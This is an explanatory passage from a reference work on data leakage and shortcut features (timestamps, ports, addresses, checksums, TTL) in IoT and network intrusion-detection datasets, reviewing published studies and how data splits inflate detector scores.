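A decision tree starts with a Gini impurity of 0.375. Its best first cut is at minute 30, which puts half an hour of purely benign traffic on one side and lowers the average impurity only to 0.333. The tree then keeps splitting any segment that still mixes benign and attack traffic. It ends up with six thresholds, at minutes 30, 40, 60, 70, 90 and 100, and makes no errors. In general, $k$ separate attack intervals with benign traffic before, between and after them need $2k$ thresholds. The thresholds depend only on when the attacks ran, so the three attacks here could be a flood, a scan and a password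 attack.

A linear model multiplies the time by a weight, adds a constant and answers "attack" if the result is above zero:

$$w\,t + b > 0.$$

With time as the only feature, this gives a single boundary at $t = -b/w$, and the model labels everything on one side as an attack and everything on the other as benign. In this recording, no boundary is more accurate than labeling everything benign, which gives an accuracy of 0.75 and a recall of zero. With the boundary at minute 90, the model detects the ten-minute final attack but raises false alarms throughout the twenty benign minutes that follow.

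Real datasets have other features as well, and often some benign traffic inside the attack intervals. Roy and Minu describe what a collection of trees can do in that case with a formula of this form:

$$f(\mathbf{x},t) = \sum_{k} w_k \; \mathbb{1}\!\left[a_k \le t \le b_k\right] \prod_{j} \mathbb{1}\!\left[x_j \le \theta_{jk}\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the ends of a time interval, $x_j$ is a feature such as packet size or duration, $\theta_{jk}$ is its threshold and $w_k$ is the weight of the rule. Each term applies its thresholds on behaviour only to flows that fall within its interval. The time conditions alone rule out the 849,395 dedicated benign flows, which lie outside every attack period. The model then only has to tell one known attack from the background traffic of the same few days, which is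 much easier.

In the experiments, adding timestamps raised a boosted-tree model's macro-F1 from 92.58% to 99.28% but left a linear model's unchanged at 90.62%. The linear model still used the timestamps, but their weights averaged about 0.26, compared with up to 5.92 for the strongest behavioural features.

Linear models can also use timestamps as a shortcut. The Mirai recording has one benign period followed by one attack period, so a single threshold at minute 74 separates the two. Linear models are protected only when the schedule switches back and forth between benign and attack traffic.

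### Why the usual splits don't expose it

A random split takes the test examples from the same minutes as the training examples. In the 120-minute recording, a conventional 20% test set would contain about a fifth of the flows from each attack, and all six thresholds would classify them correctly. The test can't measure how well the thresholds work on traffic from after the recording ends.

After the recording ends, every new flow has a timestamp later than all of the tree's thresholds, so it falls in the tree's last region. In this example that region is benign, so the detector never raises another alarm. The last region of a tree trained on the Mirai recording is "attack", so if that tree used the date and time of each packet, it would flag all later traffic.

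A capture-disjoint split, in which no recording contributes to both training and test data, is only a partial remedy. It stops a model from recognising packets from a capture it has already seen, but the model can still use timestamps to identify the day. Suppose a team records benign traffic on Monday, and on Tuesday captures the same flood at 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 o'clock. The 11 o'clock capture is used for testing and the other four for training. Since there is no benign training traffic from Tuesday, a threshold between 10 and 12 o'clock would not improve a decision tree's fit. The tree labels the whole of Tuesday as an attack, and so classifies the unseen capture correctly.

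Roy and Minu's results follow this pattern. The 99.28% with timestamps came from a capture-disjoint split, and a random split gave 99.57%. They attribute the small difference to the recording dates, which work as a shortcut regardless of which capture a flow belongs to. Exposing this shortcut would require test captures from outside the period that the training data span.

### The time model that worked on another session

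In the last row of the results table, a tree trained on packet times from session 2 of the UDP flood scored 0.866 on session 4, slightly higher than in cross-validation on session 2. Kostas and colleagues write in the caption that "time" means a timestamp, but if it does, this score shouldn't be possible.

If the sessions took place one after the other, every packet in session 4 lies on the same side of every threshold learned from session 2, so the tree would give them all the same label. Giving every packet the same label always produces a macro-averaged recall of 0.5 and a kappa of 0, but the published figures for session 4 are 0.865 and 0.722. Session 3 has the same problem. Its recall of 0.566 and kappa of 0.017 are close to useless, but they also differ from 0.5 and 0. The tree must have labelled some packets in each session as attacks and others as benign.

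The README that Kostas and colleagues published with their code identifies the notebook that converts the capture files into feature tables, but not the time field that the notebook reads.

Judging by the scores, "time" could have been the number of seconds since the start of each file, which resets for every session. What a model learned about the timing of a flood would then carry over between sessions 2 and 4 if the flood began at a similar point in both, but not to session 3 if the schedule there was different. This fits the packet-size results, where session 2 also resembled session 4 and differed from session 3. "Time" could instead have been the gap since the previous packet, which is shorter during a flood and would also carry over between sessions. But this fits the other results badly, because gaps alone seem unlikely to pick out the injected video packets so well. Kostas and colleagues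 also say that they deliberately left out such temporal information.

If the tree used seconds since the start, it scored 0.866 because the researchers had followed a similar timetable twice. If it used gaps, it had found some real evidence of a flood. Since either reading is possible, the result shouldn't count as a sign that timestamps can generalise.

### Absolute and relative time

The difference between the readings applies to time features in general. Absolute time locates a packet on a clock or calendar. Relative time is the difference between two events in the traffic, such as the gap between two packets or the duration of a connection. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the same traffic happening a week later. Every timestamp increases by the same amount $c$, and a gap doesn't change:

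$$(t_2 + c) - (t_1 + c) = t_2 - t_1.$$

Seconds since the start of a recording also pass this check, although they depend on the recording schedule. A second check, imagining that the capture had started ten minutes earlier, reveals this dependence. The gaps between packets would stay the same, but every packet's elapsed time would increase by ten minutes.

A feature can reveal when traffic was recorded even if it isn't a timestamp. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026) audits WUSTL-EHMS-2020, a medical IoT dataset recorded in a single session, whose features include a running packet counter. Because the counter only increases, it reveals the attack periods in a random split. Its effect was modest. With identifying features and TCP flags already removed, removing the counter lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all alarm thresholds, from 0.790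 to 0.734. Macro-F1 fell only slightly, from 0.808 to 0.796.

Relative time can be real evidence of an attack, because industrial controllers often exchange messages at fixed intervals and an injected message disturbs the rhythm. *IPAL* (2021) re-implements a detector by Lin and colleagues that learns the average gap between packets of the same type and how much that gap normally varies, then raises an alarm when the timing deviates from this pattern. The re-implementation closely matched the original results, but only on attack packets that the researchers had inserted into attack-free traffic. In the *Kitsune* experiments, some malicious packets never crossed the router that the detector monitored. The detector could still pick up the attacks indirectly, for instance from the less regular gaps between packets that a man-in-the-middle causes.

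Deleting every column related to time would throw away useful information. Roy and Minu put the six absolute timestamps in a separate group and kept the gaps between packets among the behavioural features. The gaps may still be shortcuts, because they also depend on network speed and the attack tool's settings, but a later attack can reproduce them, unlike an absolute timestamp.

Absolute time can also be a legitimate feature, since a login at three in the morning may be suspicious in an office that closes at six. To learn this pattern, a model needs the hour rather than the date, and many days of traffic in which both attacks and benign activity occur at various hours. If a testbed runs each attack on a single afternoon, a model can learn from the timestamps only when the laboratory scheduled its work.

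A feature's name doesn't always show which kind of time it contains. *CICIoT2023* has a feature called IAT, short for inter-arrival time, which should be the gap between packets. The statistics on the dataset's official page, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC IoT dataset 2023*, make that unlikely. The middle half of the IAT values lies between 83.07 million and 83.34 million, a spread of about 0.3%, while the middle half of the packet rates runs from 2 to 117 packets a second. Since the rate varies more than fiftyfold, the typical gap between packets must vary by much more than 0.3%, whatever the unit.

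The page gives neither a unit nor an explanation. The largest IAT value, 167,639,436, is almost exactly a tenth of 1,676,296,680, the start time of a flow listed in *CICIOT2023 PARQUET*, a version of the data in another file format. That start time is in Unix time, which counts the seconds since the beginning of 1970. The software would produce a tenth if it treated one packet's full timestamp as a gap and then averaged it over a block of ten packets. This match between two published numbers doesn't establish that IAT carries the recording date. The institute distributes its processing code with the dataset, so anyone who wants to train on IAT can check how the code calculates it.

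## Addresses, ports and connection numbers that leak through random splits

After Vela and Pellicer removed the timestamp, their model could still use addresses and ports, which can identify the machine or connection a packet belongs to. A random split puts packets from the same machines and connections into both the training and test data, so a model can score well by recognising traffic it has already seen.

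### Two routes from training data to test data

Some identifiers stay the same for a whole recording. If the attacker's computer keeps one IP address, a decision tree can separate its packets from everyone else's with one or two comparisons. The rule works on every test packet from that computer but is useless against an attacker with a different address.

Other values belong to a single connection. When a device opens one, its operating system picks a temporary source port, which appears in every packet the device sends in that connection. TCP also numbers the bytes it carries. In the thermostat's exchange at the start of this reference, the numbering might begin at 2,000,000,000, which the operating system picks more or less at random. The SYN uses up one number, so the 100-byte temperature reading has sequence number 2,000,000,001, and the hub's reply has acknowledgement number 2,000,000,101,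 the next byte it expects. There are about 4.3 billion possible starting points, so the sequence numbers of two short connections rarely overlap. The packet ID, a number in the IP header, helps the receiver reassemble a packet that a router has broken into fragments, and many systems raise it by one with each packet.

Addresses, ports and connection numbers do not depend on whether a connection is hostile. A decision tree can still learn that packets with a certain source port are attacks, and this rule can work on the test data because a random split by packet almost always puts packets from the same connection in both the training and test sets. If a connection has ten packets and each has a 20% chance of landing in the test set, the probability that a test packet's other nine packets all land there too is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million.

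A model can classify traffic accurately from ports and connection numbers alone. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) trained a boosted-tree model to recognise which application had sent a packet, a task related to intrusion detection but without attacks. The model was 93.3% accurate using only the two ports and the TCP sequence number. A neural network that read the first 600 bytes of each packet, with the addresses hidden, was 93.6% accurate.

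### Four connections, split at random

Kostas and colleagues illustrate both routes with an invented dataset of 40 packets, 32 for training and eight for testing.

| Connection | Packets | Source address | Source port | Packet IDs | Packets in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | 192.158.1.38 | 873 | 1001–1010 | 3, 5, 10 |
| 2 | 11–20 | 192.158.1.38 | 662 | 2201–2210 | 20 |
| 3 | 21–30 | 192.192.3.11 | 951 | 3701–3710 | 27 |
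| 4 | 31–40 | 192.192.3.11 | 396 | 2501–2510 | 34, 35, 37 |

One address belongs to the attacker and the other to a benign machine. Suppose the attacker is 192.158.1.38, so that connections 1 and 2 are attacks. The test set holds only eight packets, too few for any whole connection, so the training data must include packets from all four connections.

A tree that uses only the source port splits at 529 (halfway between 396 and 662) and 912 (halfway between 873 and 951), and labels packets with ports between those values as attacks. It classifies all eight test packets correctly. A tree that uses only the packet ID splits once, at 2355, and also makes no errors. A tree that uses the address makes no errors either.

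If the researcher instead trains on three whole connections and tests on the fourth, repeating this until each has been the test once, the port tree does poorly. When connection 1 is the test, the tree is trained on an attack on port 662 and benign traffic on ports 396 and 951. Its cuts are at 529 and 806.5, so it labels connection 1, which uses port 873, benign and misses all ten attack packets. Over the four rounds, it classifies only connection 2 correctly.

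| Only feature | Accuracy, random split by packet | Accuracy, whole connections held out |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | 100% | 100% |
| Packet ID | 100% | 50% |
| Source port | 100% | 25% |

The 50% and 25% depend on the particular numbers invented here, but the address gets 100% because every round leaves another connection from the same machine in the training data. Keeping connections whole therefore stops the port and the packet ID from leaking in this way, but not the address.

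A stricter split would keep all the connections that a machine starts on the same side. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026), a paper on classifying encrypted traffic, includes such a split and recommends recording which addresses and connections the two sides still share, since the name of a split doesn't show what they share. This split is impossible with the toy data because both of the attacker's connections would be on one side, leaving the other with no attacks. The testbed that Martínez and colleagues built has the same problem because it has only one attacking machine.

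Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, measured how much the split can matter on real traffic, again for recognising applications and websites rather than attacks. Published neural networks for encrypted traffic had reported accuracies of up to 98%, and most of the studies had split their data packet by packet. When Zhao and colleagues kept all packets of a flow together in either the training set or the test set, the models' accuracy at distinguishing 120 websites barely reached 40%.

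Flow features normally represent each connection as a single row, which removes most of the overlap. Some overlap remains when the software splits long connections into pieces, as Martínez's team did after 60 seconds, because the pieces share the same addresses and ports. The near-duplicate flows described earlier also remain, as *FlowCLIP* (2026) warns for encrypted traffic.

The *iot 23 preprocessed* dataset on Hugging Face is a cleaned-up version of IoT-23, a 2020 dataset of malware and benign traffic from IoT devices. According to its notes, it omits timestamps and IP addresses so that models won't overfit to them, but it still includes both source and destination ports. The first two rows are malicious connections from source port 17,576 to destination port 8,081. They match in every column except duration, where they differ by a millionth of a second. If a random split puts one row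 in the training data and the other in the test data, a model can classify the test row correctly by memorizing the training row.

The effect of random splits on IoT intrusion detection results depends on the model and the features, but removing the obvious identifiers doesn't eliminate it. Roy and Minu removed them and still got an attack recall 14 points higher with a random split than with a capture-disjoint one.

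### Identifiers in disguise

Deleting the address columns can still leave information about the addresses in the data, because the IP header checksum depends on them. The checksum lets the receiver detect whether the header was damaged on the way. To compute it, the sender treats the header, including the source and destination addresses, as a series of 16-bit numbers, adds them up, carries any overflow back into the sum, and subtracts the result from 65,535.

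A 60-byte TCP packet from 192.168.0.13 to 192.168.0.24 has an IP header checksum of 47,430 if its packet ID is zero and its other fields have common values (a hop limit of 64 and the "don't fragment" flag). The same packet from 192.168.0.50 has a checksum of 47,393, which is lower by 37, exactly the difference between the two senders' addresses. In a testbed with a handful of machines and a flood of identical packets, a decision tree could use the checksum almost as well as the address itself. Raising the packet ID by one lowers the checksum by one, so the checksum can also reveal which connection a packet came from.

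According to Kostas and colleagues, a 2023 study by Han and colleagues removed IP addresses and frame numbers (a running count of packets in the capture file) but kept a checksum. Kostas and colleagues call the checksum a hashed version of the addresses. It is a sum that many combinations of fields can produce, so it is a less precise identifier than the address.

Features computed from an identifier can keep its information after the identifier is removed. D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, found studies that grouped flows by IP address, calculated statistics for each group and then removed the addresses. In most testbeds, a machine is either an attacker or a victim for the whole experiment, so statistics for each machine can separate the classes for that reason alone.

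Banning grouping by address would be a mistake, because it also lets a detector notice that one machine is contacting thousands of others. Kostas and colleagues removed raw port numbers from *IoTGeM* but kept statistics computed from them. The most important feature for detecting floods of ACK packets was "sport sum", which they interpreted as a sign that the attack used many different source ports. A new attack can also use many source ports without reusing any from the training data.

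Replacing exact values with coarse ranges is a less reliable fix. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) tested this with ports in detectors for industrial IoT. A decision tree came to rely on one port range, which was 96 times as common in the attack traffic it had trained on as in one of the other datasets, and 435 times as common as in another. *SoK* (2025), a review of encrypted-traffic classifiers, also lists TCP timestamps as risky. These help the two ends of a connection measure delays.

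### Ten detectors with high scores

Most of the evidence that published IoT detectors have benefited from such leaks comes from a literature review by Kostas and colleagues. They searched Google Scholar for work on detecting IoT attacks with supervised learning, found about 350 articles, and discarded those that lacked IoT devices, attack detection or machine learning. Ten of the 68 studies they counted for their paper on individual packet features used these features, mostly scoring 97 to 100%.

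Five of the ten studies had at least one score of exactly 100%. The clearest exception to the high scores is a 2022 study by Friha and colleagues, with an accuracy of 91% and an F1 of 80% on the MQTTset dataset. Another 2022 study, by Ferrag and colleagues, had an accuracy of 100% but an F1 of 87%, possibly because the detector missed some of the rarer attacks.

Kostas and colleagues argue that leakage probably inflated these scores. They base this on how the papers describe their methods, and the evidence is much stronger for some papers than for others.

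The descriptions of three of the ten studies show that an identifier was among the features. Mondal and Singh (2022) used frame numbers, capture times, and hardware and IP addresses. Ferrag and colleagues removed IP addresses, but sequence and acknowledgement numbers then stood out as important features for many attacks. Han and colleagues used the checksum.

In four more studies (Friha's, Ghourabi's, Saran and Kesswani's, and Chen and colleagues'), Kostas and colleagues found no sign that the researchers had removed identifiers, and concluded that they had possibly or probably used them. This conclusion relies on the absence of any mention of removal, but deleting addresses is so routine that a paper might not mention it.

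The remaining three papers had removed most of the identifiers, and the concern with them is mainly how the data were split. Anthi and colleagues wrote two of them. In the earlier one, they state that they isolated the test data from the training data, but Kostas and colleagues couldn't tell how. Kostas and colleagues attribute the remaining problem in the third paper, by Bertoli and colleagues, to attack traffic that is too easy to tell apart.

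The published format of the data makes a careless split more likely. Five of the studies used ready-made feature tables with one file per attack and no session information. Researchers who use these tables have to take training and test examples from the same file, and Kostas and colleagues found no sign in any of the five papers that the split had kept each connection entirely in one set.

The review gives good reason to distrust the ten detectors' scores, but it can't show how far any particular score would fall with the identifiers removed or with a better split, because it didn't include retraining the detectors. The drop might be large for Mondal and Singh's detector, which had the addresses, and very small for one that had a few ports among many useful features.

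### Merged sessions and separate sessions

Kostas and colleagues tested this idea on IoT-NID, where each attack has several sessions. They merged the first two sessions of an attack and trained decision trees to separate attack packets from benign ones, using one session-based identifier at a time. They evaluated the trees with ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times. Then they trained on the first session alone and tested on the second.

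In most cases across the four attacks plotted, the identifier did better in cross-validation and had little success across sessions. Leakage would produce this pattern, because a random split puts connections from both sessions in both the training and test sets, while a new session has new ports and sequence numbers.

However, the comparison changes two things at once. In cross-validation, the tree trains on both sessions, so it sees the second session's attack settings and timetable as well as parts of the connections it is tested on. A third test that merged the sessions but kept each connection within a single fold would have shown how much of the drop came from shared connections and how much from other differences between the sessions.

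Testing on separate sessions also does not prevent a model from relying on fixed identifiers. The same smart speaker and camera appear throughout IoT-NID, and if they keep their addresses, a rule based on an address can still work in a new session, as it did in the toy example.

Destination port was the exception to the general pattern. It did very well for Telnet brute force and HTTP flooding, both in cross-validation and across sessions. Telnet, an old protocol for remote login, normally uses port 23, and web servers normally listen on port 80. The attacker has to send packets to the service's port, so the port stays the same from one session to the next and its performance doesn't depend on leakage through shared connections.

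Kostas and colleagues were suspicious of such simple trees and attribute the result to the low complexity of the data. If almost nobody in the recording uses Telnet legitimately, a tree can separate the Telnet attacks from normal traffic with two cuts, one on each side of port 23. On a network where people browse unencrypted websites or a camera has a web page for its settings, the same rule for port 80 would flag legitimate traffic as attacks.

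### Destination port in ten datasets

D'hooge and colleagues had already studied this problem in 2022, using flow records from ten public datasets, most of them recorded on office or enterprise networks with few or no IoT devices. They noticed that researchers usually remove addresses and source ports but often keep the destination port. They list 29 published articles that kept at least one of these values or a feature derived from one. In the most cited article, which had 169 citations at the time, an automatic feature-selection method had picked the destination port as one of the best features.

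D'hooge and colleagues removed every column except the destination port and the label, and merged all attacks into one class. They then randomly discarded examples from the larger class until the two classes were the same size, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model was a random forest of ten trees, each at most 16 levels deep and trained on half the training data. They repeated each test ten times. They also tested the forest on the discarded examples, which all belong to one class, to check that the balancing hadn't distorted the result.

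| Dataset | Accuracy, all attacks (%) | Recall, all attacks (%) | Accuracy on separate subsets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, random split | 90.0 | 90.1 | – |
| ISCX-IDS2012 | 66.3 | 34.0 | 57.9–100 |
| CTU-13 | 70.6 | 90.0 | 71.1–99.2 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.7 | 82.3 | – |
| CIDDS-001 | 71.2 | 81.4 | 70.7–89.7 |
| CIDDS-002 | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.6–97.3 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 91.8 | 99.1 | 94.5–99.6 |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6 | 100 | – |
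| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7 | 93.3 | 55.2–100 |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 92.6–99.3 |

The abstract gives the range as 70 to 100%. That is true of most of the results but not quite all, as ISCX-IDS2012 shows.

Scans are the easiest attacks to pick out. A scanner tries hundreds or thousands of ports, while the simulated users in a testbed need only a few, mainly for web browsing and email. A decision tree can learn the users' ports and label everything else an attack. CIDDS-002 consists of scans, and in CTU-13, a set of botnet recordings, the best results came from the scenarios in which the bots scanned for open ports. In password guessing, all the attack traffic goes to one login port. If the simulated users never log in that way, the port alone identifies the attack. Accuracy on the brute-force recordings was between 99.6 and 100%.

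The forest needed little data to learn this. When D'hooge and colleagues also trained it on 20% of the examples and tested it on the other 80%, the scores were often only slightly lower.

NSL-KDD, a corrected version of a 1999 dataset, gives a better idea of what happens when the attacks change, because its separate test set includes attacks absent from the training data. It has no port column, but it names the service each connection was for, which D'hooge and colleagues treat as the same information. When a model used only the service, accuracy fell from 90.0% with a random split to 75.4% with the official test set, and recall fell from 90.1% to 65.6%, because some of the new attacks targeted other services.

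### When attacks and benign traffic share a port

The low scores in the table occur because attacks and benign traffic share a port. In one part of ISCX-IDS2012, for example, a botnet floods a web server, and 32,034 of the 32,183 attack flows go to port 80. Most benign flows also go there because the simulated users browse the web. The forest labelled flows to port 80 as attacks. It caught every attack in the test, but its accuracy was 57.9%, and it raised false alarms on 84% of the discarded benign flows.

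In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the port did little to distinguish benign traffic from infiltration, in which the attacker works from a machine inside the network. The same five ports were the most common in both kinds of traffic, in about the same proportions, and accounted for 75% of the flows in one recording and 66% in the other. Classifying flows by port was 55.2% accurate in the first recording and 63.7% in the second, but it was often more than 99% accurate on other attacks in the same dataset.

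A port separates the classes only when the dataset's makers happened to give the attackers and the simulated users different services. UNSW-NB15's makers noticed this risk and left the port out of the training and test sets they prepared. They kept a service column, but that column alone gave only 56.7% accuracy, partly because the services differ between the two sets.

Balanced classes make some of the other scores look better than they are. In CIC-IDS2017, the forest caught 99.1% of attacks but also flagged 15.4% of the discarded benign flows. If one flow in a hundred were an attack, 10,000 flows would produce about 99 correct alarms and 1,525 false ones, so only 6% of alarms would be real. D'hooge and colleagues acknowledge that balancing may understate the false-positive rate. Balanced classes are useful for their aim of showing how well the port predicts the label, because a forest that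 learned nothing would score 50%.

### Addresses, source ports and times

They repeated the experiment with the other values that identify machines, connections or recordings.

| Only feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source address | often 100% |
| Destination address | 60% to above 99% |
| Source port | 60% to above 90% |
| Time | about 70% for UNSW-NB15, 85% or more for the others |

The destination address distinguishes attacks from normal traffic because the attacker usually targets machines inside the testbed, while the simulated users also contact servers on the internet. The time results are another case of models learning the attack schedule.

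The source port result is odder, since the operating system picks the port and the attacker usually doesn't care which. But operating systems pick from different ranges. D'hooge and colleagues report that on the first author's computers, Linux used ports 32,768 to 60,999 and Windows used 1,025 to 65,535. If all attackers ran Linux, all benign machines ran Windows, and each system picked evenly from its range, about 56% of the Windows ports would lie outside the Linux range and be identifiable as benign. A decision tree that labelled everything inside the Linux range an attack would then have an accuracy of 78% on balanced classes. It wouldn't need to have seen any of the test connections, so keeping each connection entirely in either the training or the test set wouldn't prevent this.

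### Should a detector know the destination port?

A sensible argument for keeping the port is that many attacks exploit a particular service and so must target the port it uses. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) makes this case for a detector trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, noting that password guessing concentrates on ports 22, 3389 and 445, and attacks on websites on ports 80 and 443. The destination port was one of the three features that together provided most of that detector's predictive signal. *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment* (2026) also keeps the port, for CIC-IDS2017, on the grounds that unusual volumes of traffic to common ports are a sign of attack. These are two of the datasets on which D'hooge and colleagues got about 90% from the port alone four years earlier.

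On the *Kitsune* data, Vela and Pellicer got a macro-F1 of 0.9997 for telling scans from everything else, using only the source and destination ports. The same two features gave 0.394 when the model had to distinguish all the attack types. They attribute the first result to the great variety of ports that a scanner contacts. That variety is real evidence of a scan, but it is visible only across many connections, like the surplus of half-open connections in a SYN flood. A model trained on rows with one connection each can learn only which port numbers occurred in the scan. To use the variety, it would need a count of the different ports that a machine has contacted recently, which Vela and Pellicer include in a later version of their detector.

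D'hooge and colleagues concede that the argument about services has some merit in theory, but they reply that the existing datasets can't support it because nobody balanced the ports when generating the traffic. They add that balancing wouldn't make the port a useful feature. If every port had the same proportion of attacks, the port would predict attacks no better than chance, and if the proportions differ, it becomes a shortcut. They therefore recommend that researchers remove it, reviewers send back papers that keep it, and dataset makers stop publishing it.

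A port number that appears equally often in attack and benign traffic is useless by itself, but it may still help in combination with other features. Fifty short connections in a minute are normal for a web browser on port 443 but alarming on port 22, which is used for remote login. A model without the port would have to apply the same threshold to both. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), a study of shortcuts in encrypted traffic, likewise advises against treating any feature as harmful everywhere.

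For the current datasets, though, the recommendation seems right. A model can learn what is unusual on port 22 only from a recording that includes many ordinary logins on that port. If the only logins are the attacker's, the port number is enough to classify them correctly, and a decision tree doesn't need to use the number of connections.

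## Why testbed datasets contain such features

The attacker's logins ended up being the only ones on port 22 by accident. A testbed produces only the traffic someone has set up, and ordinary remote logins are easy to forget when the aim is to record attacks.

Recording a working network would avoid such gaps, but it has drawbacks that dataset makers can do little about. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that anonymising a capture to protect users makes it less useful, because researchers can't test a detector that reads payloads on data without them. On a busy network, researchers may be able to keep only a sample of the packets, which leaves connections incomplete. Labelling the traffic afterwards is harder still, because even specialists may struggle to judge a connection, and the detectors they could check against may give conflicting results. Infected machines also send some harmless traffic,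 so labelling everything they send as malicious would introduce errors. The attack a researcher wants to study may also not occur during the recording.

A testbed avoids most of these problems, but the researchers have to choose every detail of the traffic, from the page the attacker requests to the victim's operating system, or leave it at a default. Any setting that differs between the attack and benign traffic can become a shortcut.

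### A detector that reads one byte

This problem is older than IoT datasets. In 1999, MIT Lincoln Laboratory made a dataset for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues describe the testbed in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (2000). The testbed imitated a small government site, and the team launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types against its Unix and Windows machines.

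Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, tested the dataset with a detector that "could not possibly work". It reads only one byte of the first packet of each incoming connection. During a week of attack-free traffic, it records which of the byte's 256 values occur. Afterwards it raises an alarm at any other value, unless another new value appeared in the past minute. They used two earlier weeks of data to choose promising bytes, then ran the detector on the official test weeks, which contained visible traces of 177 attacks.

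| Byte | Attacks detected / false alarms, simulated traffic | The same, mixed with real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 / 41 | 4 / 0 |
| Time to live (TTL) | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Packet size, low byte | 15 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

The best version detected 45% of the attacks. In the original evaluation, the top four of the 18 systems detected 40 to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms.

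For the last column, Mahoney and Chan mixed in an equal number of hours of traffic from their department's server, and nearly all the detections disappeared. The simulated background came from only 29 outside addresses, half of which appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, so a new address almost always meant an attack. The real server had 24,924 visiting addresses, and more than half of them first appeared in the second half of the recording. Four attacks were still detectable from the first address byte. They were floods with forged sender addresses from an unused range, which is a sensible reason for an alarm.

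The TTL is a counter in each packet that the sender's operating system sets and every router on the way lowers by one. In earlier work, Mahoney and Chan noticed that many attack packets in the DARPA data had a TTL one lower than the background traffic. They believe this happened because the attacks and the background came from different physical machines, even when both used the same sender address.

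They also tried LERAD, their own more capable detector, which learns rules about several features of a connection. At 100 false alarms, it detected 87 attacks in the simulated traffic and 30 in the mixed traffic. They judged that the feature behind the detection made sense for the attack in 49 of the 87 cases and 25 of the 30, so the share of plausible detections rose while their number fell by about half. LERAD discards rules that raise alarms on attack-free traffic, and it discarded about half of its rules when they added the real traffic.

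Merging recordings from two places had removed most of the old differences, but five implausible detections remained. All five depended on the destination address, which Mahoney and Chan couldn't fix because all the real traffic they had added went to one server.

*Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) found that the data showed extreme variation over time and lacked the damaged and odd packets that real networks carry.

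The TTL is also a shortcut in UNSW-NB15 (2015), where the TTL and the protocol were enough to separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. The TTL appears to reveal the operating system, and the attacked machines ran a different mix of systems from the machines that received benign traffic. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) examines UNSW-NB15 and six other datasets, and Robert Flood's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (2025), gives the full account.

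This also affects research on evading detectors. Sheatsley and colleagues had used UNSW-NB15 to test AJSMA, a method that alters attack records until a model misclassifies them. It worked against decision trees 17% of the time. Flood simply gave every attack record a benign-looking TTL and protocol, which fooled every model tested. The two evaluations weren't identical, but the result makes it hard to use this dataset to compare evasion methods.

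### Six design flaws

Flood calls such problems "bad design smells", after the programming term for signs of questionable code. A smell is only a warning, and the data may still be fine for some purposes.

To find them, Flood grouped the flows of each attack by destination port and by the number of bytes in each direction, looked up a sample flow from each group in the packet capture, and answered six questions about it. Flood then devised automatic tests and ran them on 68 attack classes. Every test in the table except the last gives a score from 0 to 1, and high scores are bad.

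| Flaw | Meaning | Automatic test | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | The attack hardly varies | Average similarity of two flows from the same cluster | ToN_IoT denial of service, 0.99 |
| Traffic collapse | A failed attack leaves one trivial pattern | Largest share of near-identical pairs in any cluster | ToN_IoT backdoor, 1.0; CSE-CIC-IDS2018 FTP brute force, 1.0 |
| Highly dependent features | One feature unrelated to how the attack works gives it away | Best F1 of a random forest with one feature | All four Bot-IoT attack classes, 0.98–1.0 |
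| Unclear ground truth | Background traffic has an attack label | Share of flows to ports of background services | UNSW-NB15 "Generic", 0.98; ToN_IoT man-in-the-middle, 0.56 |
| Wrong labels | The label doesn't fit what the flow does | Share of flows whose nearest neighbours mostly have another label | CIC-IDS2017 infiltration, 0.81 |
| Artificial diversity | Faults in the test network make similar flows look different | Share of TCP packets sent again | Bot-IoT, over 34%; CIC-IDS2017, over 15%; normally up to 3% |

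Bot-IoT and ToN_IoT are the two IoT datasets among the seven. The others contain mostly office or enterprise traffic, or recordings of infected computers.

Flood also ran four of the tests on 12 anomaly-detection datasets from other fields, most of them real rather than simulated. The tests raised warnings about three times as often on the network data. But a diversity score around 0.9 means little, because 11 of the 12 comparison datasets scored 0.80 or higher. The one-feature test separates the two groups much better. Eleven of the 13 attack classes in the two IoT datasets scored at least 0.97, compared with one of the 12 comparison datasets.

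None of these scores proves a flaw. A high one-feature score could come from real evidence of an attack, although Flood examined the features and found few connections to how the attacks worked. The neighbour test can also mistake a difficult class for a mislabelled one. The background-port test was wrong about 20% of the time on CTU-13, because the malware in that dataset uses DNS. Flood did not ask the datasets' makers to check the findings.

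### One tool, one setting

Attack traffic usually lacks diversity because a researcher ran the attack tool once, with one configuration. In CIC-IDS2017, all the denial-of-service attacks requested the same default web page under the same network conditions. As a result, the total server response was within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of the attack flows, and no benign flow had a response of that size. This is the same problem as the UDP flood with a single packet size, except that here the size depends on the page the victim sends back.

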